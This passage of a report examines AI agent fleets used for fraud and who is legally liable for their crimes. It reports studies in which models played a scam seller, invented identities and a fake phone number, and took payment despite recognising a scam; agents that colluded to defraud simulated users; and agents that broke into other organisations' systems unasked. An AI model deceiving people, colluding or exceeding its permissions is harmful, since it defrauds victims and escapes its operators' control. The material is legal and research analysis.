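An operator who uses hosted models also needs models that will carry out the fraud. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. A buyer who hesitates can pay $35 first and the rest on delivery. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, or 1,200 across all ten models, and the same model also played the buyer.

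The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. Grok 4.7 refused every time, but eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. When a model played the seller, three types of buyer paid about nine times out of ten. The fourth, who wanted some evidence of a real and reachable person, paid only 21% of the time. Some models invented an identity to satisfy this buyer. Kimi K3 gave a made-up phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid every time.

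The 61% measures the models' willingness to play the seller, not how many people would pay, because the buyers were also models, with instructions about what would persuade them. Even as a measure of willingness it needs careful reading, since the instructions never mentioned a scam or said that the furniture would not arrive, and an honest seller could have used much of the same text. The clearer cases are the 133 conversations in which the seller identified a possible scam and still took the money. One model's reasoning included the line "I do intend to deliver". Whether the model recognises the scam hardly matters to a criminal, who can withhold the fact that the goods will not arrive and have an unwitting model talk to the buyers.

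The experiment also provides real prices for the break-even model. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 2.5 cents per payment, and less than half a cent with four of the models. At half a cent per conversation and a $35 fee, one payer in 7,000 conversations would cover the cost of the language model. The conversations were short, and buyers who paid usually did so by the third turn. A romance scam that lasts for weeks costs more because the agent has to keep sending the model some record of earlier messages.

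### What happens when agents work together

A fleet might also gain from coordination, for example by having one agent vouch for another. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When AI Agents Collude Online* with MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, a simulated social network covering 28 kinds of fraud. In the main experiments, ten malicious agents tried to get money from 100 agents that played ordinary users. They could post, comment and send private messages.

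When the malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and could share information privately, they defrauded 41% of the users, compared with 17% when they could not. The agents commented on one another's posts, which made the posts more visible, and 41% of users dealt privately with at least two of them. The share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose from 11% with a limit of five rounds to 60% with a limit of forty. A fleet can hold forty-round conversations with everybody, while a human scammer has to limit how many to hold.

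The results depended heavily on the models. Most other models defrauded far fewer users than DeepSeek-R1. When Ren and colleagues ran the simulated users on a stronger model, the share defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 agents fell from 11% to 1%. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would be defrauded. The comparison with and without collusion is more informative because everything else stayed the same.

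The researchers tried three defences against agents running on DeepSeek-V3, which defrauded 15% of users when nobody intervened:

- Warning labels on fraudulent posts and in private chats reduced the share to 10%. Within private chats, however, the success rate rose slightly, from 46% to 50%.
- A monitoring agent that read public activity and banned suspicious accounts reduced it to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of the malicious agents and banned no ordinary users.
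- Sharing information about fraud among all the users reduced it to 2%, and the benefit was nearly as large when only half of them took part.

Elsewhere in the paper, runs with the same model and number of agents produced rates between 11% and 18%, so the effect of the labels could be chance. The other two reductions are too large to be chance, but both could be harder to achieve on a real network, where operators can replace banned accounts and many victims are too ashamed to warn others.

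### What still limits a fleet

Squire notes that a working scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. The break-even formula should include these costs. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that setting up a profile, often with purchased identity documents, cost $70 to $100. If an $85 profile lasts for 100 conversations (again an invented figure), it adds 85 cents to the cost of each, 17 times the five cents for the model. The break-even rate rises from 0.01% to 0.18%. When conversation is nearly free, the supply of accounts can determine how large a fleet is profitable.

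Criminals can also buy equipment for this. A phone farm is a bank of real or rented phones that operators control with one program to create and run accounts. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Human Security bought and took apart a ready-made kit, and estimated that a scam operation could run one for $2,790 a month. The estimate covers the means of making accounts, but not how long they last before platforms shut them down.

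Live video is a weaker barrier to fraud than it used to be. The dating studio hired people for video calls, but the insiders described brief calls with face-swapping software as routine in scam compounds. A person still has to be on camera for these calls, so the number of calls depends on the number of staff.

Agents can recruit some of these people themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job advertisements, called bounties, from RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Ninety-nine (32.7%) had been posted through channels meant for software rather than through the website. This does not prove that agents wrote them, because people can use those channels too. Agents operating a browser may have posted some of the others.

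Two coders independently sorted the suspicious bounties into six classes of abuse:

- creating accounts or supplying login details, at a median of $13 per worker
- standing in for somebody else, at $60 an hour
- gathering or checking information on the spot, at $10
- manipulating social media, at $1 per worker with up to 500 places in one bounty
- passing on one-time login codes, at $60 in the only example
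- abusing referral and promotional offers

A fraud fleet needs the first two for accounts and live calls. Across all 303 bounties, excluding two joke bounties, the median price was $25 per worker.

The number of jobs advertised does not show how much work was done. Workers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places offered, and 35 of the 37 bounties marked as completed showed no worker hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent proof, but the advertiser never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 bounties with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same bounties, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially if advertisers changed their wording. Still, the site could have caught much of this abuse with very little effort.

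None of the six classes involves moving stolen money, which may be the hardest part to automate. Herley observed that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but emptying the accounts requires recruiting and managing mules, who pass the money on. A scammer gains nothing from a payment that the bank can reverse. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study said that gangs give the final extraction to their most skilled staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If agents took over every scripted conversation in the Myanmar division, about 40 people would remain, and a fleet that found more victims would give those people more work.

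## When is an operator guilty of a crime its agents carried out?

An operator who sets up a fleet to defraud people is guilty of fraud even if the agents write every message. The case is harder when the operator set a lawful goal and the agents broke the law to reach it. Guilt then depends on what the operator intended, knew or suspected, and on which of these the offence requires. US federal law and the law of England and Wales usually give similar answers.

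### An operator who intends the fraud

The main American charge would be wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to get money or property by deception. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The offence covers anyone who sends a transmission or causes one to be sent, so prosecutors don't have to show that the operator wrote anything. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 punishes a person who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to gain money or cause a loss. The offence is complete once the person makes the representation, even if nobody believes it.

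Courts dealt with software that acts on its own long before AI agents existed. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the early internet. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. Morris had meant the program to enter computers without permission, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he also intended the damage.

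Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, applies the same reasoning to agents. If a user tells an agent to hack, a court would probably treat the agent as a tool and the user's intention as the relevant one. An executive order of June 2026 directed the US Justice Department to prioritise such cases but created no new offence.

An operator can be guilty without having chosen the victims. Intending to defraud whoever replies is enough for fraud, and under the English Computer Misuse Act 1990 the intention to get into a computer need not be directed at a particular one. The extortionists imagined by O'Keefe and colleagues would be guilty even though their agent chose the teenage victim and the sum to demand.

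### Whether a machine can be an accomplice

Some of criminal law's rules for crimes involving several people work differently when all but one of the participants are machines.

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unwitting human to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Krook cites an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. An American federal statute likewise treats anyone who wilfully causes another to commit an offence as the main offender. A court may not need this doctrine for an AI agent, since it can treat the agent as a tool, like a gun or a computer virus.

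Complicity makes a person guilty for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. An agent cannot be an accomplice because it is not a legal person, but people involved with a fleet can be, including business partners, resellers and taskers.

Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. In English law, a person is not guilty of conspiracy if the only other party is a child under ten, and presumably the same would hold, for a similar reason, if the only other party were a machine. A lone operator with a thousand agents is therefore not a conspirator. This matters most in the United States, where a conspirator can be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to advance the plan, even without ordering them. A lone operator could not be convicted on this basis when an agent goes further than planned, as the boss of a human gang could be when a member does.

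Prosecutors can still charge a lone operator before any money changes hands. Both countries punish attempts, and England also makes it an offence to possess software for use in fraud.

Operators may also face charges for a crime they did not plan, for instance if agents told to sell fake watches start blackmailing customers. Since the UK Supreme Court decided *R v Jogee* (2016), foreseeing the extra crime has not been enough by itself to make somebody guilty as an accomplice in English law, though a jury may infer intention from it. Krook writes that the operator would be liable if they foresaw the extra crime as a possible outcome, but he relies on a 1985 decision that the court rejected in *Jogee*.

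### "Make me lots of money"

Suppose an operator connects 500 agents to email and a payment account and tells them to "make me lots of money", the instruction in Krook's example. Without being asked to, some of the agents take deposits for goods that do not exist, and others use a leaked password to copy a competitor's customer list.

The possible charges require different states of mind:

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove about the operator's state of mind |
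|---|---|
| Wire fraud (US) | Intent to defraud |
| Obtaining information by hacking, under the CFAA (US) | Intentional access, with awareness of the facts that made it unauthorised |
| Reckless damage by hacking, under the CFAA (US) | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about the damage |
| Fraud by false representation (England) | Dishonesty, intent to gain or cause a loss, and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue |
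| Unauthorised access to a computer (England) | Intent to get access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
| Impairing a computer (England) | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent to impair the computer or recklessness about doing so |

Recklessness is relevant only to the two offences that involve harm to a computer. Even for those, the prosecution must also prove that the operator intended the access or knew that the act was unauthorised. An operator who realises that a fleet might hack somebody, and runs it anyway, has therefore not necessarily committed any of these offences.

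Wilful blindness falls between recklessness and knowledge, and courts treat it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe a fact is very probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. English courts also treat people who deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious as if they knew.

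### If the operator knew nothing

An operator who honestly believed that the agents were running a lawful business is not guilty of any offence in the table. Alston & Bird suggest that courts may ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of a vague instruction, particularly when the operator knew that the agents had strong hacking skills. But the CFAA punishes only knowing or intentional conduct, and a careless person can fail to foresee something obvious. Foreseeability can therefore help to show that the operator knew, but a court must still find that the operator did know.

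The operator's legal position changes once they discover what happened. A user who discovers the pyramid scheme from Krook's example and leaves the agents running to collect more deposits now intends the fraud. Spending the money can also be a crime, because English money-laundering law applies to anyone who deals with the proceeds of crime while knowing or suspecting where they came from.

English law may go further and require the operator to intervene. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, even if by accident, and then failed to take simple steps against it. Switching off a fleet is also a simple step, but *Miller* concerned damage to property and a court might not extend it to fraud.

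### If the operator saw warning signs and carried on

Suppose that buyers complain about missing goods, the payment company warns of too many refund requests, and the operator keeps the fleet running without reading what the agents wrote. Redirecting complaints to an unread folder after seeing the first twenty looks much more like wilful blindness than failing to read thousands of conversations, which is not wilful blindness because nobody could read them all. Wilful blindness may be easier to prove with a fleet than with a single agent, because a fault in the agents' shared definition produces the same complaint repeatedly.

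The English fraud offence fits these facts well. An operator who knew only that its agents' statements "might be" untrue can be guilty if the prosecution also proves dishonesty and an intention to gain by the statements. The court would also have to accept that the operator makes the statements its agents compose. Some American courts go nearly as far by letting a jury treat reckless indifference to the truth as intent to defraud.

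For the stolen customer list, complaints about missing goods don't help the prosecution, because no one could learn from them that a password had leaked. According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Lawyers disagree about what follows when a company's agents have hacked before. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told CyberScoop that only the first company it happened to could say it didn't know. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, considers it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins.

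Raj's view fits the wording of the CFAA better. The CFAA requires intentional access, and an operator who knows that agents sometimes hack knows only that there is a risk. A warning about a particular system is stronger evidence of intent. In a civil case described by Alston & Bird, Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI browser was entering customers' password-protected accounts, which the customers had allowed. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, largely because the access had allegedly continued after Amazon revoked its permission, but the injunction was on hold in July 2026 while Perplexity appealed. An operator who has received a letter like Amazon's can hardly claim not to know that the access is unauthorised.

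Repeated warnings matter even more when recklessness is enough for guilt. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, discusses *People v. Knoller*, in which two large dogs killed a neighbour. Their owner had ignored about 30 incidents and advice to muzzle them, and a jury convicted her of murder. California's highest court held that this form of murder requires the defendant to be aware of endangering another person's life, but not to intend to kill. A fleet operator who ignored similar warnings about agents that endanger lives could face a similar charge. Fraud and hacking have no such rule, so *Knoller* is a weak guide to the case of the 500 agents.

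### If the operator switched off safeguards

The operator might also have deleted an instruction not to mislead customers, removed a step that required human approval for logins, or replaced the model with one that never refuses. These changes are evidence of what the operator expected the agents to do next, though none is in itself a crime under the offences above. Alston & Bird include disabled controls and excessive permissions among the facts that could help prove knowledge or intent.

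The strength of that evidence depends on the reason for the change. An operator may remove an approval step because it is slow, or a filter because it blocks harmless work. A message complaining that the filter "keeps stopping the agents from promising delivery" would be far stronger evidence than the change alone. The Chinese dating studio described earlier left even clearer evidence by instructing its personas never to admit to being automated. If an operator knew that its agents were virtually certain to lie once the safeguard was gone, an English jury could find that the operator intended the lies.

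### When a company is the operator

A company has no mind, so courts need a rule for deciding whose guilt counts as the company's. American federal courts use respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision against the New York Central railroad, a company has been guilty of crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If a sales manager orders a fleet to defraud customers, the company is guilty along with the manager.

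Extending the rule to a crime that no employee intended would require treating the agent as the employee. Just Security expects corporate guilt through AI to become more likely as companies delegate decisions, and expects courts to ask whether the agent's act was within the scope of its "employment". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if the reports on the agents that broke into Hugging Face said "OpenAI employee" wherever they say "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The obstacle is that existing law recognises the mental element of a crime in an employee but not in software.

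Under a UK offence in force since 1 September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if it fails to prevent certain frauds by people who work for it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the offence, which carries an unlimited fine. An organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: a turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The fraudster can be an employee, a subsidiary, an agent in the legal sense, or anyone else who performs services for the organisation, and must intend to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew about the fraud.

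The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. Government guidance recommends risk assessment, training and monitoring, among other measures. For a company that runs a fleet of agents, these measures could include checking samples of the agents' messages and investigating unusual numbers of complaints.

The offence of failing to prevent fraud requires somebody to have committed a fraud, and in law an AI agent cannot commit one. At the company whose agents harass customers to stop them cancelling, a manager might learn that the agents are also making false statements about cancellation fees and let them continue because revenue is rising. The manager may then have committed fraud, and the company may be guilty of failing to prevent it. If no human knew about the false statements, there is no underlying fraud. The offence's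 size threshold also excludes many of the operators described in this report, such as one person with a laptop.

Smaller companies can still be guilty of crimes their leaders commit. Under the traditional English rule, as Krook describes it, those leaders are the few people who represent the company's "controlling mind and will". For fraud and other economic crimes, Parliament widened the rule in December 2023 to cover senior managers acting within their authority.

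### Prosecutions so far

Prosecutors have been able to use existing offences to charge people accused of using AI to deceive. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme to steal about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists seven counts against each man, for wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and two conspiracies. None of these offences is specific to AI. The men are presumed innocent, and extradition requests were pending when the charges became public. The allegations concern imitated voices and images, so the case is unlikely to test how the law applies when agents act alone.

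An earlier New York case more closely resembles the use of an agent fleet. In 2024, prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with wire fraud for allegedly collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play AI-generated songs billions of times. The bots followed fixed scripts, and the alleged fraud was the purpose of the whole operation, so intention is easy to establish.

The closest example of a machine acting unexpectedly is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, according to Just Security. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service, and she pleaded guilty in 2023. Her job of watching the car was much more clearly defined than that of an operator who is supposed to supervise 500 agents.

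As of July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case under the CFAA over hacking by agents that nobody had told to hack. Tucker reports that the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could charge a company that tests its agents recklessly. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under current law. The text of the CFAA supports Bailey, since even its offence of reckless damage requires intentional access.

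### Krook's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers could neither predict nor control. Krook argues that agents have now brought the gap into criminal law. His paper announces three scenarios:

- **A misaligned agent.** A user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. The user and the developer did not intend the crime, and the agent cannot be guilty.
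- **An unknown user.** The user hides behind a proxy or shell company, so nobody can establish who gave the instructions or what they were.
- **Several layers of agents.** A user directs a team of agents, which start other agents and hire taskers. Each participant may know only part of the plan, as in a terrorist organisation divided into cells.

Krook later adds two scenarios, one with a user who intentionally bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime and one with a group of users who have no clear chain of command. He considers the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker in each of the five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. In one outcome, the user with criminal intent is clearly liable. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine there is none.

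The gap in liability is smaller than the count makes it look. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, which is no more liable than a gun is for a shooting. Others concern developers who may have done nothing wrong. The ten conditional outcomes aren't gaps, because guilt nearly always depends on what a person knew or intended. An unknown user who commits a crime is still guilty, though the police may be unable to trace them or prove who they are.

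The remaining cases are misaligned agents and crimes by layered agents that no human foresaw. The problem they pose is partly old. The law already has ways of deciding when an employer shares the blame after telling an employee to make lots of money and asking no questions. But an agent, unlike an employee who commits fraud, cannot go to prison. This leaves a real gap when no human is guilty, though it does not follow that somebody else deserves punishment. Compensation, which does not require proof of a crime, may serve many of the victims better.

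The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to doubt that a model from a law-abiding company would commit crimes for a user who never asked for any. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed cases in which their models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and the companies describe these as accidents. These cases show that crimes without a guilty human can happen, but not that such crimes are common in ordinary use, where far fewer agents are trying to break into anything.

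### What taskers need to know

A tasker is usually guilty only if they knew what they were helping with. English courts require an accomplice to know the "essential matters" of the offence. Krook imagines an AI agent that divides a terrorist attack into errands, such as buying fertiliser, renting storage and finding out where a sports event will take place. Each errand is legal, and a person who does only one of them may be an innocent agent, like Saunders's wife.

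Such a plan is hard to carry out because the agent has to find tasks that reveal nothing, and a tasker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may be wilfully blind. A person who made video calls for the dating studio would be an accomplice if they knew that the studio was deceiving users and meant to help. Somebody who sells a one-time login code for $60 would find it harder to claim ignorance than somebody who delivers a Pepsi.

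In England, a tasker who handles money while suspecting that it comes from crime can already be committing money laundering. This is stricter than the new duty of care that Krook suggests might develop for a tasker whom an agent asks to accept a huge transfer.

Krook also writes that people who help a would-be robber are not liable if the robbery never happens, unless they encouraged it. That was broadly the old common law, but since 2008 England has had offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, which apply whether or not anybody commits it. These offences still require a guilty state of mind, so they don't affect the unwitting tasker.

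### Proposals for new offences

Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers when the risk is common knowledge. He says a user who releases an agent is like the keeper of a dangerous animal, who can be liable without fault under the Animals Act 1971. That Act concerns civil claims, however, and a criminal record is much more serious than having to pay damages. Some crimes, such as pollution and speeding offences, do carry strict liability, but mostly for regulated activities or with modest penalties.

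Convicting an operator of fraud would be unfair if the operator had tested the agents, limited their permissions and read the complaints. The threat of conviction could also discourage lawful uses without affecting professional fraudsters, who are already guilty under existing law. Much would depend on the meaning of "common knowledge". After the publicity about the 2026 break-ins, a court might decide that everybody knows agents can hack, and the offence would then cover almost anyone who gives an agent internet access. Krook accepts that his test would probably involve foreseeability in practice, which brings it close to negligence.

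Strict liability seems hardest to defend for taskers, who know and earn the least. Krook himself observes that when the user is unknown, the tasker may be the only person the police can find, which gives them a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. Removing the need to prove knowledge would strengthen that incentive.

His second proposal is an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. Prosecutors could then bring charges before a victim loses money, and the offence would punish a deliberate choice. But people also test safeguards for research, as Krook acknowledges. Companies would also determine what counts as a crime by deciding what their models refuse. Limiting the offence to people who intend to commit a further crime would meet both objections, but the offence would then overlap with English offences of possessing software for fraud and obtaining tools for hacking,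 so it would add fairly little.

For developers, Krook suggests finding a company's state of mind in its systems and policies, without identifying a guilty executive. He borrows the idea from Australia, where the High Court used similar reasoning in a 2024 civil case under consumer law, against a private college that had removed checks protecting students from unsuitable enrolments. The approach would work against a company that removed safeguards and then profited from the results, but it would do little about misconduct that no reasonable system would have prevented. Krook also wants strict liability for developers whose agents cause systemic harm, as with chemical spills, but he concedes that methods of bypassing safeguards have survived many years of research.

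Under current American law, developers are rarely guilty of their customers' crimes. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. The managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers, and juries convicted several of the managers. FedEx allegedly kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but gave them the same service as other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. A company that serves a general-purpose model resembles FedEx, while a reseller that advertises unmonitored accounts to scammers would look more like Backpage.

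US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the CFAA to punish developers who fail to take reasonable precautions when they know, or should know, that their agent can hack. This negligence standard is milder than strict liability but much broader than the present CFAA. The Taiwanese report describes operators as liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage, which leaves unclear whether a merely reckless operator would be guilty. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*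 (2026).

### Punishing the agent

Some scholars would fill the gap by holding the agent itself responsible. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor use the term "hard AI crime" for acts by an AI system that would be crimes if a human did them, and for which no human is to blame. In a 2024 article, they ask whether the threat of a penalty could change a machine's behaviour, rather than whether the machine deserves punishment. Krook reports that they propose a punitive regime for AI, separate from criminal law. This avoids having to show that an agent can feel guilt, but it works only if the agent considers the penalty when deciding what to do.

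Krook doubts that any penalty could be properly targeted at an AI agent. If the authorities shut down one running copy, the operator can start another in seconds. If they ban the whole model, they also cut off everyone who used it lawfully. Prison has no effect on software. He also considers a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that can hold money and pay fines. A fine would then have some effect, though mainly because it would take money the user had put in.

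Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, is more open to making agents responsible. He argues that each independent decision-maker is responsible for what it accepts and does, but that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it. He imagines the law treating agents first as objects, then like children, and only later as responsible individuals. Even on that timetable, punishing today's agents would be premature. It could also give operators an excuse, since a company could give up the agent that sent the messages for punishment and keep running the business that deployed it.

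## Who has to compensate the victims?

An operator who is not guilty of any crime may still have to pay for the harm. Civil law can require compensation for carelessness as well as for deliberate wrongs, and its standard of proof is lower than criminal law's. The 500 agents told to "make me lots of money" would harm buyers who paid deposits for goods that did not exist, and a competitor whose customer list some of them copied. Both the buyers and the competitor could sue the operator, but most of their claims would either depend on what the operator knew or exclude purely financial losses.

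### Claims against the operator

The buyers' simplest claim is for breach of contract. They paid for goods they did not receive, so they can demand their money back without proving that anybody lied or was careless. The agents' independence makes little difference, because software can make contracts on a business's behalf under American law.

Victims who had no contract with the operator have to rely on tort. The table lists the main claims.

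| Claim | What the victim must prove | Does it cover purely financial loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care, and meant the victim to rely on it; the victim did so and lost by it | Yes |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable damage | Usually only if the two had some special relationship |
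| Vicarious liability | Somebody in a relationship like employment committed a wrong closely connected with their work | Yes, if the underlying wrong does |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused damage | Usually not |

An operator who planned the deception is liable for fraud even if the agents chose their own words, but one who honestly knew nothing is not. Some operators in between are also liable in a civil claim, because English courts since *Derry v Peek* (1889) have treated a statement as fraudulent if the speaker did not care whether it was true. Californian law goes further and allows claims for negligent misrepresentation against people who had no reasonable ground for believing what they said.

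A Canadian dispute over a chatbot suggests how courts might apply that idea to software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, describes the case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead him. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally well to an agent that takes deposits.

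Negligence seems to be the right claim against an operator who set a lawful goal but failed to supervise the agents. Reasonable care might include limiting the agents' permissions, testing them and reading a sample of the complaints. The agents' independence matters because operators have to guard only against risks that a reasonable person would foresee. An operator can plausibly call an agent's first strange act unforeseeable, but not after the agent has acted strangely many times.

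In negligence, the larger obstacle is often that the victims lost only money. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the company. English courts take a similar approach. The deceived buyers, unlike the competitor, are in a better position than those businesses because the agents dealt with them directly.

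The competitor could instead sue under the CFAA, the American hacking law. As Alston & Bird explain, the Act lets victims of hacking sue for business losses and the cost of investigation and repairs if the loss reaches a set threshold. But the victim must prove knowledge or intention, as a prosecutor must. Trade-secret law may be more useful because it also applies to a business that has reason to know a secret was improperly obtained. A letter from the competitor would give the operator reason to know.

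### Treating agents like employees

Vicarious liability for fleets would help victims a great deal, because the operator's ignorance would no longer be a defence. But it applies only when somebody else has committed a wrong, and in law an AI agent cannot commit one.

A court could get around this by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been liable. That comparison works reasonably well for negligence, where the test is how a reasonable person would have behaved, but less well for fraud, which depends on what the speaker believed.

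The court would also have to decide which acts count as part of the agent's work. Employers generally don't have to pay for harm that employees cause while acting purely for their own ends. An agent has no personal activities outside its work, so nearly everything it does could count, and an operator's liability would then be wider than an employer's. The obvious exception is an agent hijacked by an outsider. Supporters might accept the wider liability on the grounds that an operator who can start a thousand agents in an afternoon should perhaps bear the risk of doing so.

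Product liability is mainly a claim against whoever made or sold the product, so it rarely helps victims recover from an operator who only uses a model. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue, as Air Canada tried to, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule, Civil Code section 1714.46, as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

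Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available (California Legislature, 2025).

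The operator of the 500 agents therefore cannot argue in a Californian court that the agents did it rather than the operator, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do. In a negligence case these arguments rely on much the same evidence, so the practical effect may be small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which a defendant had succeeded by blaming the AI, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wrote that the bill did not make it easier for victims to prove a case.

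AB 316 may matter more as agents become more capable. Businesses are often not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, and defendants might otherwise have argued that their agents were contractors. The law probably prevents that defense in California.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles in Europe a question that divides American courts. It covers AI systems whether they run on the customer's device or over the internet. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case they count as new.

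The victim doesn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer is liable, and if it is outside the EU, the product's importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, and national laws cannot cap it.

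However, the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. It compensates individuals, not companies, for only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally

Recital 24, in the explanatory text before the articles, adds that pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. A buyer who sends €500 for furniture that does not exist therefore has no claim under the Directive. The competitor has no claim either, because it is a company and because copying a customer list leaves the original intact. Leaks of personal data fall under data-protection law instead.

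A user of a fake dating app might have a claim if the deception caused a recognised psychological illness. The user could then recover lost earnings and the cost of therapy, but probably not the money spent on the app, because that loss did not result from the illness. The user would also have to show that a defect in a product caused the harm, which could be difficult because a model that wrote affectionate messages as instructed may have worked as its developer intended.

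The Directive is more promising for victims of a hijacked agent. If an outsider plants instructions that make a badly secured agent delete somebody's family photographs, the manufacturer remains fully liable. But the Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product becomes liable for the defects, but the victim can claim only if they can find the company.

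Each country's law still governs other civil claims. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of them easier to prove. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, courts would have presumed in certain cases that the AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

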